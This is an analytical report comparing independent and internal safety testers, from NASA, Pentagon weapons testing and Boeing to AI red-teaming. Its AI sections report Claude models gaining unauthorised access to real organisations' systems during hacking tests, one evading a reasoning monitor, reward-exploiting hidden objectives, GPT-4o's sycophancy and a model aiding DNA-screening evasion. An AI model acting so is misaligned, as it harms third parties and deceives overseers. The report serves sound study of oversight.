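In 1990 the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, concluded that NASA did not have an independent and effective safety organisation. Reviewers made the same criticism in 1999 and 2002. The 2002 reviewers proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for every launch, so that it could stop any launch.

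Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. After foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but shuttle managers refused. The team then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown the damage. They used a computer model designed for debris 400 times smaller than the piece that had hit the wing, and no safety officer stepped in. The engineers had raised a possible problem, but they could not get the evidence they needed and nobody with authority supported them. The accident investigation board said safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's analysis or argue in a meeting where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability".

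The board therefore called for an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical standards and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under the recommendation, as Spaceflight Now reported it, only this authority could waive a standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and headquarters would fund it directly.

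Under this arrangement, a manager who wanted to fly with an unmet standard would have to convince the authority, whereas before, a worried engineer had to convince a programme manager to stop. NASA had granted waivers for unmet standards on 3,233 of the 4,222 parts and hazards in the most critical categories, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The board took its examples from the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes and from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch. It credited the corporation with a failure rate of 2.9% for the launches it verified, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and payloads, so independent checks may explain only part of the gap.

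NASA created some independent engineering capacity before it flew the shuttle again in July 2005, according to BTW Media, but the shuttle also shed a large piece of foam on that flight. NASA then lost no more shuttles before retiring them in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had previously lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two in three chance of completing the last 22 flights safely.

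### The Pentagon's independent test director

In the US Defense Department, the programme offices that develop and buy weapons run developmental tests to see whether a design meets its specification. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use the weapon in conditions that resemble combat. Before 1983, the officials in charge of buying weapons also oversaw the operational tests. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), reports of conflicts of interest, inadequate tests and weapons that performed badly led Congress to create a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The armed services still run the tests. The director approves their plans and reports on the results to the secretary of defense and to Congress, but cannot stop a weapon from going into production.

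Five years after the change, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* found that tests under the new director were still not rigorous enough and tended to make weapons look better than they would probably be in combat.

By 1997 the situation had improved. GAO studied 13 weapons and found that the director's office had led to more testing in eight cases and had reached a different conclusion from the service's in five. For the C-17 transport aircraft, the office insisted on testing whether large numbers of paratroopers could jump safely from planes flying in close formation. The test confirmed limits, and the Army had still not approved such jumps. Independent testers can also help a programme. When the office made the Army compare its new Apache helicopter directly with the old one, the new model proved about eight times as survivable.

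The five disagreements are relevant to honest reporting because they gave the secretary and Congress a second opinion that the service alone would not have provided. GAO did not establish which opinion was right in each case, and it had no comparable set of weapons without the director's oversight.

The office (DOT&E) later reported in *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* that 48 of the 75 operational tests in fiscal 2015 revealed significant problems. In 29 of those 48, at least some of the problems were new. All five of the new survivability problems were cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which are closer than the other problems to what an AI red team looks for.

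Most of the significant problems were already known before the test, often because a programme had started it intending to fix them later. Even so, the test could change how seriously people took them. A contractor had already seen faults in a system that defends Navy ships against missiles, but nobody made the repairs a high priority until an operational test showed that the ship could fail to engage incoming cruise missiles. That result made it much harder to keep rating the faults as minor.

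These figures do not distinguish the effect of independence from that of realism. Operational tests come later than developmental ones and use ordinary crews, so they would probably uncover new problems even if a programme office ran them. The armed services often complained that the director asked for needless tests. A later GAO review found that the services could name significant disputes in only 42 of the 454 programmes the director oversaw from 2010 to 2014. GAO examined ten of the 42 closely and found that only a few involved considerable delay or expense.

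Testers still often join programmes too late. In a report with 13 recommendations, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve them when a programme first plans how to buy a weapon. According to GAO, the department fully accepted seven of the recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

### The 2025 cuts

In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the test director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth wrote in his memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), that some of the office's functions were redundant and hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a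 year.

The director still reports to the secretary and to Congress, so the cuts reduced the office's capacity but not its formal independence. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff who assess individual weapons said they now had to cover more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The end of a support contract also interrupted their access to test data for about two months. The staff thought troops had become more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

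In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) opposed the cuts, drawing on the full audit. It also reported that the number of weapons under the director's oversight fell from 265 to 173. The testing office lost most of its senior civilians, whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes. By February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster route to production, and its staff worried that the services would use that route to avoid tests. Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the director's legal duties.

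This is decent evidence that the office now examines less, and with less expertise, though much of the evidence comes from the office's own staff, who have a stake in its size. It is too early to say whether more faults are going undetected, because a weapon can take years to reach the troops and even longer to fail in use.

The effect will also be harder for outsiders to measure, because on 30 July 2026 the office put 25 years of unclassified annual reports behind a login that requires a military identity card. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). That worry is reasonable, but the reports also contained counts of new and known problems, which outsiders could have used to tell whether the smaller office was missing more.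 The public still had no access at the end of August (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

### Model reviewers at JPMorgan

Banks use mathematical models to price assets and estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US banking regulators, issued guidance on the risk of such models being wrong. The regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get changes made. They said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. They thought separating reviewers from developers would strengthen the incentives, but did not treat independence as an end in itself. Developers could do some of the validation if someone independent reviewed their work.

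JPMorgan Chase had a separate Model Review Group when its Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. That January, the office was exceeding its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. The office had developed a new model for calculating this figure, and the reviewers approved it at the end of the month. The office's reported risk then fell by about half.

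The bank's task force published an account of the failure in January 2013. Staff had run the new model by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably made prices look half as volatile as they were. The reviewers had seen some of the operational weaknesses and approved the model anyway. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the investment office was pressing for approval.

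The reviewers did not work for the traders, but the pressure still reached them. They also examined the method more closely than the spreadsheets that implemented it, which contained the worst error. An AI red team could make the same mistake if it attacked a model thoroughly but never examined the software around it. The faulty risk model made the bad trades look safer than they were while the traders added to them, but it did not cause them. Nobody has published a list of the bad models that the review group rejected, so we can't tell from this case how often its reviews worked.

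### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

In the United States, aircraft makers' own employees do much of the checking that the law assigns to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA lacks the staff to examine every part of every design, and the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft well. Until 2009 the FAA appointed the Boeing employees who did this work, and they reported to FAA engineers. After that, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

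Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving a false reading. In its final report, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not tell the regulator.

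The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these representatives. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey is much better evidence than a few anecdotes, but it measured perceptions and did not connect the pressure with particular safety decisions. Pressure also affected the regulator. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing in other disputes about its aircraft.

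In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in appointing individual representatives and prohibited companies from interfering with their work. Boeing also reorganised the unit, though the representatives remained its employees. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in Boeing's decisions about salaries and layoffs.

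Giving the whole job to the FAA might not have caught the flaw either, since its engineers would have relied on Boeing to explain how the software worked. The clearest failure was in reporting. People representing the FAA had the right access and knew the relevant fact, but it did not reach the agency.

### What case histories can't settle

Institutions usually reorganise their checks after a disaster, when they change many other things too. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, grounded the shuttle for 32 months and replaced the directors of three centres. After the MAX crashes, Boeing changed the plane's software to compare two sensors. If the same failure never recurs, that may be due more to the new design than to the new reporting line.

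Investigators also start from the failure and work backwards. To learn whether dependent testers miss more, one would need to know how many programmes with equally dependent testers had no accident, but commissions don't investigate those programmes. The Columbia board looked at successful organisations, but it chose them because they were successful. Nobody has checked how many other organisations had the same structure and a worse record.

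A tester's influence is even harder to trace when it leads developers to fix flaws before the test. If a contractor repairs a weapon because its engineers know an independent test is coming, the test finds no flaw and the tester appears to have contributed nothing. In its study of 13 weapons, GAO acknowledged that the deterrent effect of the director's oversight could not be quantified. Embedded testers' contributions are also hard to measure, because they may persuade a colleague to fix a flaw before anyone writes it down.

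Case histories are much more useful for disproving a general rule than for proving one, because a single clear exception is enough. NASA's headquarters had a separate safety office before the Columbia accident, and JPMorgan had separate model reviewers before its loss. A company that only moves its testers to another department therefore has no reason to assume that serious problems will come to light.

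## What have inside and outside testers found in AI systems?

Since 2025, AI companies and the organisations that test their models have published enough results to give some idea of what inside and outside testers find and miss. Most of these results concern Anthropic, so they may not be typical. The testers also worked under very different conditions, so the results are not a fair comparison of the two groups.

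| Testers | Position | Target | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty participants, 2026 | Outside | Anthropic's filters against biological weapons | Not stated | Weeks to months |
| Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, 2026 | Inside | The same filters | Not stated | 24 to 48 hours |
| UK and US government institutes, 2024–25 | Outside | Several versions of Anthropic's filters | Unprotected models, design documents, the filters' scores | About a year |
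| METR, 2025 | Outside | A written argument that a model was safe | Unredacted drafts, answers from staff | About ten weeks |
| Four teams in an auditing experiment, 2025 | Varied by access | A model with a planted fault | Three teams had the model's internals and training data, one had neither | Up to three days |

### Attacks on safeguards

Anthropic uses classifiers, filters that read a model's conversations and block dangerous material. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it had outdone all its bug bounty participants combined, a goal it had planned to meet by January 2027.

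Between 20 April and 11 September, Anthropic ran bounties for outsiders who could get past its biological weapons classifiers. It also built an automated red-teaming system and tested it on the bounties' eight questions, against three generations of the classifiers. Across the 24 pairs of question and classifier, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. It took a day or two, while the bounties took weeks to months.

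This is a strong result on the task Anthropic measured. The speed also matters, because a company that can run an attack in two days can repeat it on every new version of a filter. But the 24 pairs aren't independent trials, since the same eight questions recur and successive classifiers probably share some weaknesses. The questions were also chosen beforehand, so the comparison can't show who would be quicker to think of a danger missing from the list.

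Anthropic designed the comparison, ran it and judged the result. It has promised a fuller account but has not yet said how much computing power the system used, or whether the system had information about the classifiers that the bounty participants lacked. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the insiders used an automated system and the outsiders were people competing for a reward. An outside organisation with the same system might have done just as well, so the result is good evidence for automated attacks but hardly any evidence for keeping testers inside the company.

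Government testers had more help than bounty hunters usually get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked several versions of the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found a range of vulnerabilities before and after the company deployed the classifiers. Anthropic patched some of these, but one attack worked so broadly that the company restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack.

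Anthropic attributed the more sophisticated findings to the testers' deep access and their sustained contact with the company, which was daily at critical times. The testers could work on models with no, partial or full protection, and they knew which weaknesses the company had already recorded, which might otherwise have taken them weeks to rediscover.

This is again a company's account of its own safeguards, and Anthropic had an interest in presenting the problems as solved. But admitting that outsiders kept breaking its filters went against its interests, so that finding is fairly credible. At the time, Anthropic thought that bounties produced many varied reports, while expert teams were better at finding subtle attacks. Its automated system has since outperformed the bounty participants, but the company has not published a similar comparison with the government teams.

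### Companies testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some external safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well as Claude or better on most of Anthropic's alignment tests.

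OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a system operator's rules well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

A rival company is an unusual outside tester. Its staff know as much about attacking models as the developers do, they bring their own tests, and their managers lose nothing if the other company's product is late. But a rival may have a commercial reason to exaggerate its findings. In this exchange, each company knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, which probably discouraged exaggeration but could also have led them to soften their criticism.

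The exchange can't show what the companies' own testers had missed without a list of what each company already knew about its models, since some of its rival's findings may have been on that list. The models were already in public use, so the findings came too late for the original release decisions, but they could still help with repairs and with the next models.

### Two reviews of the same safety argument

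A written safety argument is harder to test than a filter, because there is usually no attack that simply works or fails. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own to be very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both endorsed this assessment, with some doubts about its reasoning and evidence.

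Bowman and colleagues made three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. They also examined nine specific routes to harm, such as the model poisoning its successors' training data.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic addressed many of these by revising its report.

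METR's main objection was to Anthropic's claim that a model with harmful motives would find it hard to conceal them without working out a strategy in writing, where staff or monitoring software might notice. METR replied that concealment might be more like a habit, which the model could pick up in training and follow without writing anything down. In the same way, a model might learn to recognise a test without mentioning it, which would make its good behaviour in Anthropic's tests weaker evidence than the company thought. The third significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotage on some of the nine routes.

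A question from METR also led Anthropic to correct a factual claim. If developers reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. METR asked Anthropic how much of this pressure its training had applied, and Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff looked again at evidence the company already had and found that the amount might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its argument.

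METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, so that it could compare what they said with those answers. It completed only one interview before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistency.

The agreement between the two reviews is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review early in the process. The draft probably saved METR time and pointed it towards weak parts of the argument, but it means METR did not reach its conclusion independently.

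### METR's reviews in 2026

In March 2026, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, for which Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. However, it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and it suspected there might be more like it. It also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

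In May, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's separate argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and framing that made it unreliable. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because newer evidence, including its own tests of the model, suggested that the model could not automate research in the important fields.

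METR's review found that a company's conclusion about the level of risk was probably correct but rested on inadequate evidence. The review would count as another endorsement if judged only on whether METR agreed with that conclusion. The finding still matters for detection, even though it did not change the risk estimate, because the same method could give the wrong answer about a more capable model.

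METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with very different levels of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

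The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a disagreement about severity, like a tester rating a flaw "high" when the developers have rated it "medium".

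Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed four companies and reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Outside testers with deeper access may see more that a company wants to keep secret, which can make their findings harder for anyone else to check.

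Outsiders with deep access also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*.

### How much access changes what testers find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than the ability to send a model questions and read its answers. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors who see only outputs may miss rare failures. When they do find one, they may not be able to tell what caused it.

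Casper and colleagues distinguished two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine and alter the model's internal workings, so they can search for attacks more efficiently or retrain a copy to uncover hidden abilities. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results. The UK and US institutes had some outside-the-box access when they saw the designs of Anthropic's safeguards.

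Companies can object that wider access increases the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues answered that auditors could examine a model through controlled connections or on secure premises, under legal duties like those that already bind auditors in other industries. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. An attacker who steals a model's internals can do far more damage than one who steals a few of its answers, so a company has good reason to be more careful about white-box access.

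*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) comes closest to testing this argument. The researchers taught a model about supposed errors in the scoring system that developers use to reward good answers, then trained it to exploit some of them. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it had been taught would score well. For example, it had been taught that recipes with chocolate scored higher, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

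Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data, questioning the model and looking for recognisable concepts among its internal signals. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

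The result fits the argument, but one unsuccessful team is a very small sample. Different people might have succeeded with the same limited access or failed with more. The team had access to neither the internals nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

METR raised another doubt when Anthropic cited this experiment, and a later one with AI auditors, as evidence that it could detect misaligned models. METR was not surprised that auditors had caught a fault so broad, common and easy to trigger, particularly when they could read the training data. It thought the experiments provided little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch a rarer or more sophisticated fault.

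Even so, the experimenters knew what was wrong with the model, so they could tell when testers missed it. Most published tests lack this advantage. When METR or a government institute tests a real model, nobody has a complete list of its faults to check the findings against.

### Checks that find nothing

Anthropic tried an extra review of its training, which checked whether a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages agreed with its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. In the same October update as the bounty comparison, the company reported that this review found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught. It stopped running the review routinely, and a later attempt on another sample also flagged nothing.

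The existing reviews may have been good enough that another layer was a waste of effort. Or both layers may have missed the same things, which is more likely if similar people or models ran them and looked for similar problems. Planting bad examples in the data would help to tell these explanations apart. The finding comes from a company's brief report on itself, so it is only weak evidence that a second check is unnecessary.

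METR had warned about a similar weakness in 2025 and suggested that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that claims of finding no worrying ones would be more convincing. Events the following summer gave some support to that advice.

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting the search, and the earliest dated from April.

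Anthropic had run these tests with an outside partner, Irregular, which had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet when they should have been isolated, and neither company had noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The records needed to discover the problem had existed for months, but no one had a reason to search them until a competitor's disclosure.

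The first search also missed an incident. In August, while Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, they found another set of test runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, and the search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the search worked, although its designers already knew what those incidents looked like.

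METR therefore helped uncover the fourth incident before it had begun its investigation, because insiders had to prepare material for it. The incident happened in January. In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR had taken some comfort from the absence of major incidents since the model's release. The January case doesn't contradict this, because METR was referring to public use and the incident happened in testing with an earlier version. But it does show that a lack of known incidents is little reassurance.

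The incidents were easier to find than to judge correctly. In July, Anthropic judged them closer to operational mistakes than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, the company concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. It also said it should not have relied on a model's own words to make such strong claims about what the model believed. The company corrected its own first judgement, although it did so after agreeing to an outside investigation.

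Anthropic acknowledged that nothing in its pre-release tests had led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never given its models a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. It later tried several kinds of monitoring software on the incidents, and most kinds would have caught most of the incidents. But one new kind, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model had reasoned that nothing was real and the monitor accepted this.

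Outside testers can also fail to contain a dangerous model, even when they have the independence and expertise to test it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), on 4 August the UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

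### Why these results are not a fair contest

To learn whether inside or outside testers are better at finding problems, a company would have to give both groups the same model, access and number of days. It would also have to plant faults, so that it could count how many each group missed. Marks and colleagues did much of this, but they compared groups with different levels of access rather than inside and outside testers.

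In the other cases, the differences in conditions could easily explain the differences in results. A government team with a year and a copy of the safeguards' design should find more than a bounty hunter with neither. METR found mistakes in arguments partly because Anthropic had asked it to review arguments, and bounty participants found ways past filters because Anthropic paid them to. Insiders also repair many faults before outsiders see the model, which hides some of the insiders' work and leaves outsiders with the faults that are harder to find.

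Publication also skews the comparison, because the public hears about a larger share of what outsiders find. A company can fix an internal finding without telling anyone, while METR normally publishes at least a summary of its reviews. Bounty reports and government findings mostly reach the public through the company, which can choose the ones that make its fixes look good.

Companies could get more out of the testing they already do by publishing how many problems inside and outside testers both found, because this overlap helps estimate how many both groups missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next. Suppose inside testers find 20 serious problems and outside testers find 15, with 10 on both lists. The outsiders found half of the insiders' problems, so they may have found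 about half of all the problems, which would make the total about 30. The two groups found 25 between them, which would leave about five that neither found.

The estimate is too low if both groups tend to miss the same difficult problems, as people with similar training often do. It also works only if each group finishes its list before seeing the other's. Anthropic gave METR its internal team's draft at the start of the 2025 review, so even a full list of both teams' objections could not show how many problems both had missed.

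## Who must fix a reported problem, and who can stop a release?

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even with the company's biological filters switched off, but this one refused only 2.1%. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI changed the model, and when SecureBio repeated the test, the new version refused every request. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model to the public four days later.

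The outside testers found the fault, the developers fixed it, the testers checked the fix, and OpenAI kept the power to decide on release. A perfect score on the same test is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the reported fault, but weaker evidence that the model would refuse similar requests in forms SecureBio hadn't tried.

### Disputes over severity

OpenAI could have argued that this fault was minor, because the model refused every request when its normal filters were on. SecureBio argued for taking it seriously because attackers might get past the filters and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers. Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them determines whether the fault must be fixed before release.

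*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains why findings about AI systems are open to dispute. Testers can usually reproduce, explain and rate an ordinary security flaw without much trouble. But when a prompt gets a model to produce something that seems harmful, they may not know how often the prompt would work, why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. People may also disagree about whether the output is harmful.

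Testers can measure how often a problem occurs by repeating the same prompt. When Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias, its members sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. Neither the fix owner nor the tester should decide alone, because the fix owner would be setting the urgency of their own work and the tester could rate every problem "high". A company therefore needs someone with no stake in either the repair or the finding to settle disagreements, and needs to name that person before a release date is close.

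### Who repairs and who retests

Microsoft's AI Red Team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to deal with them. The main reason to divide the work this way is that developers know the system well enough to change it safely, whereas testers may only be able to suggest changes. In one case, the red team found that a video-processing service used an outdated component. An attacker could upload a specially made video to make the service access parts of Microsoft's internal network. The service's developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment, so that a similar flaw would do less damage.

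Having developers fix reported problems also gives them more reason to avoid repeating their mistakes, and it leaves testers more time for attacks.

The tester who found a problem is usually the best person to retest it after the repair. She knows why the attack worked and can change its wording, language or format to see whether the repair covers more than the original example. The developer who made the repair wants it to pass and may stop after one successful check.

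There is still a good case for letting testers who find a problem help fix it. They often understand the weakness better than anyone else, and can warn developers early that a proposed filter would be easy to get around. But a tester who helped design a filter has an incentive to think it works. A company can keep most of the benefit by letting that tester advise on the repair and having a different tester do the retest.

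### Microsoft's cycle of breaking and fixing

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which they call break-fix cycles. Microsoft used such a cycle in Phi-3's safety training, where the developers retrained the model on the red team's findings. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) report in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* that in each round the developers taught the model to prefer the better of two answers, and staff ran standard safety benchmarks before the red team attacked again. They say the cycle significantly reduced the harmful content the models generated in a range of scenarios.

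Repeating the tests matters because a repair can introduce a new fault, and if the company tests only once, nobody has attacked the repaired version. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that "purple teaming", in which people continually attack and defend the system, may make attacks more expensive than a single round of testing. Developers can also learn the testers' usual attacks over repeated rounds, so a company could bring in new testers for the last round.

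Someone also has to decide when to stop, because repeated testing and fixing never removes every failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They therefore set a more modest goal, borrowed from computer security, of making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This goal makes sense for fraud, where one can estimate the gain. It is less helpful for a terrorist who wants a biological weapon, or for a model that does harm without any attacker. In those cases, whoever decides to stop is accepting a risk that nobody can value in money.

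### Project Zero's deadline

Google's Project Zero looks for security flaws in software, including other companies' products. It separates finding from fixing about as cleanly as anyone does. Its researchers report a flaw, and the vendor is responsible for repairing it. The researchers have no authority over the vendor, but they do set a deadline.

Google Project Zero's policy (2019, since updated) gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix. If users can install a fix within that time, Project Zero publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the fix became available. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline. The vendor can dispute how serious the flaw is, but it gains little by doing so because Project Zero publishes the details either way.

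In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which vendor received the report, which product the flaw affects, when it filed the report and when the 90-day deadline expires (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). The technical details remain private. Willis (2025), who works at Project Zero, argues that a flaw isn't fixed for users until they have downloaded and installed the update. One company may repair a chip driver, for example, while the companies that build the driver into their products have yet to pass the repair on. Through the early notice, those companies learn that a repair is on its way.

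The deadline puts pressure on the people who must fix the problem, but before an AI release the pressure usually falls on the testers. If a finding is still unresolved the day before the developers' launch date, the easiest solution is for the tester to agree that it can wait. A company could reverse this with a rule that an unresolved serious finding automatically postpones the launch.

Project Zero's threat to publish is harder to copy, because it works only if the team is willing to release details of an unrepaired flaw, which could help attackers. A red team could hardly publish a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen. Developers may also be unable to repair a model properly in 90 days, and a deadline could push them towards a narrow filter that blocks only the reported wording. But an AI company could announce that it has an unresolved finding and say when it expects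 to fix it, much as Project Zero does in its early notices.

### The warning about GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company came to release the update.

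Before each launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to the new version in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". This time, some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly reported it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The company had also run A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and their reactions are compared with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between these more precise results and the subjective impressions of a few experts, and it chose to launch.

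Neither set of numbers could have established whether the update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the A/B tests relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. The update had also introduced those ratings as a training signal, so the A/B tests partly measured the user approval that the model had just been trained to win.

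By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had picked up on a problem its other measures missed.

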